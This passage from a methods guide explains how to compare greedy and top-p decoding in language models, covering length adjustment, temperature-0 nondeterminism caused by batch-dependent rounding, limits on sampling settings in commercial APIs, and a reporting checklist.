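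Adjusting for length makes sense if raters or judge models reward length that users don't want, as automatic judges often do, or if the team has a narrower question, such as whether top-p chooses better words in replies of the same length. Zhang and colleagues made every passage exactly 30 tokens long because quality is hard to judge in very short text. That made the passages easier to compare, but the ratings couldn't reflect when each method would have stopped. Adjusting for length would be especially misleading for a method such as DoLa, which often failed to end its replies properly, because the length of its replies was a symptom of that fault.

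Comparing only pairs of similar length may also leave out the pairs where greedy decoding cut a reply short or top-p sampling produced a rambling one, which are the cases where the choice of method matters most. The main result should therefore be the unadjusted win rate, with the length-adjusted rate reported next to it. If the two rates differ, asking raters whether the longer reply contained anything useful that the shorter one lacked would help explain why.

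### Why greedy decoding can give different replies

Greedy decoding can give different replies to the same prompt across repeated runs at a temperature of 0, although the design so far treats it as giving only one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to changes in how busy the server is.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240. Real models use more digits, but they also add far more numbers.

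A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The batch size affects how the software divides up the sums, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The same request can thus produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. This rarely changes which token is most probable, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a recipe calls for sugar, flour and either "eggs", with a probability of 0.500, or "butter", with 0.499. A tiny rounding difference makes "butter" more probable, and the rest of the text follows from that word instead.

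Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model generates text, its output does not vary between identical runs because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, though many people believe this is the cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data always gives exactly the same result.

To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

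That software is slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after the lab had sped up one of the slowest parts. The delay hardly matters for a study with a few thousand replies, so the team should use such software. If they can't, they should run greedy decoding several times per prompt and treat its replies as draws too.

The differences in wording may not matter to raters, since "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, but they can affect scores. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and others in which accuracy on the same test varied by more than 10 per cent between runs at temperature 0. They also note that final answers tend to be more stable than the text around them.

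Joshi and colleagues oppose making identical output the default goal, because they think it hides a model's uncertainty. That is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy reply, but it is no reason to avoid the slower software in this study. The software also works with sampling, and variation between top-p replies then comes from the decoding method rather than from other users' traffic.

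Companies that serve models over the internet offer weaker guarantees. Some let developers set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a fixed seed gives the same response only on a best-effort basis. A company may also update a model without changing the model's name, so a team should alternate between the two methods throughout the study. If the team collected all the greedy replies in one week and the top-p replies in the next, the effect of an update in between could be mistaken for an effect of decoding.

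### What outsiders can test on current products

Outside researchers can't run this study on many leading commercial models. The table summarises the rules for late 2026, based on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and *Claude Platform release notes*, and Google's developer guide.

| Model | Can developers change temperature and top-p? |
|---|---|
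| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Trying to can cause an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently yes |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No, the settings have no effect |

The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an inference. Anthropic warns that the model's output may lack its watermark, a hidden pattern that marks the text as AI-generated, if a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. This implies that developers can still change these settings.

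A model that silently ignores a setting is more likely to mislead researchers than one that returns an error. If a model ignores temperature, a team could compare temperatures of 0 and 1, find no difference and wrongly conclude that people don't care about temperature. To check for this, the team can send one open-ended prompt 20 times at each setting. If the replies are equally varied, the setting probably has no effect.

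Switching off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Terra would allow a comparison of top-p and greedy decoding, but the result would apply only to that mode, and the model reasons by default. In a reasoning model, the decoding method also affects the hidden reasoning before the reply, so the difference between the two methods could be larger or smaller.

OpenAI also tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities when reasoning is on. Without these probabilities, outsiders can't calculate the entropy of the next token or estimate how much top-p sampling would remove. They can still sample many replies at the default settings and measure how much they differ, or have people choose the best of several. Neither method would show how the replies would change under greedy decoding.

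Instructions are the main remaining control over style. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists and tables and may reuse phrases across sessions, and the company suggests prompts to reduce both. The same study design would work for comparing two such prompts.

### Reporting checklist

A report on a comparison of decoding methods should include:

- the question, the main result and the planned number of judgements, with the date on which the team fixed them
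- the exact model version, numerical precision, system prompt, chat template and length limit
- every decoding setting, including defaults, and the software that applied them
- the number of settings tried for each method, and whether the tuning prompts were separate
- the source of the prompts, and the numbers of prompts, replies per prompt, raters and judgements
- the wording of the questions, and how the software randomised the order of the replies
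- the win rate and the share of ties, with a margin of error that allows for shared prompts and raters
- the A/A result, and how much greedy replies varied between runs
- reply lengths, the variety of replies to the same prompt, and the number of serious failures
- the prompts, replies and individual ratings, so that others can check the analysis
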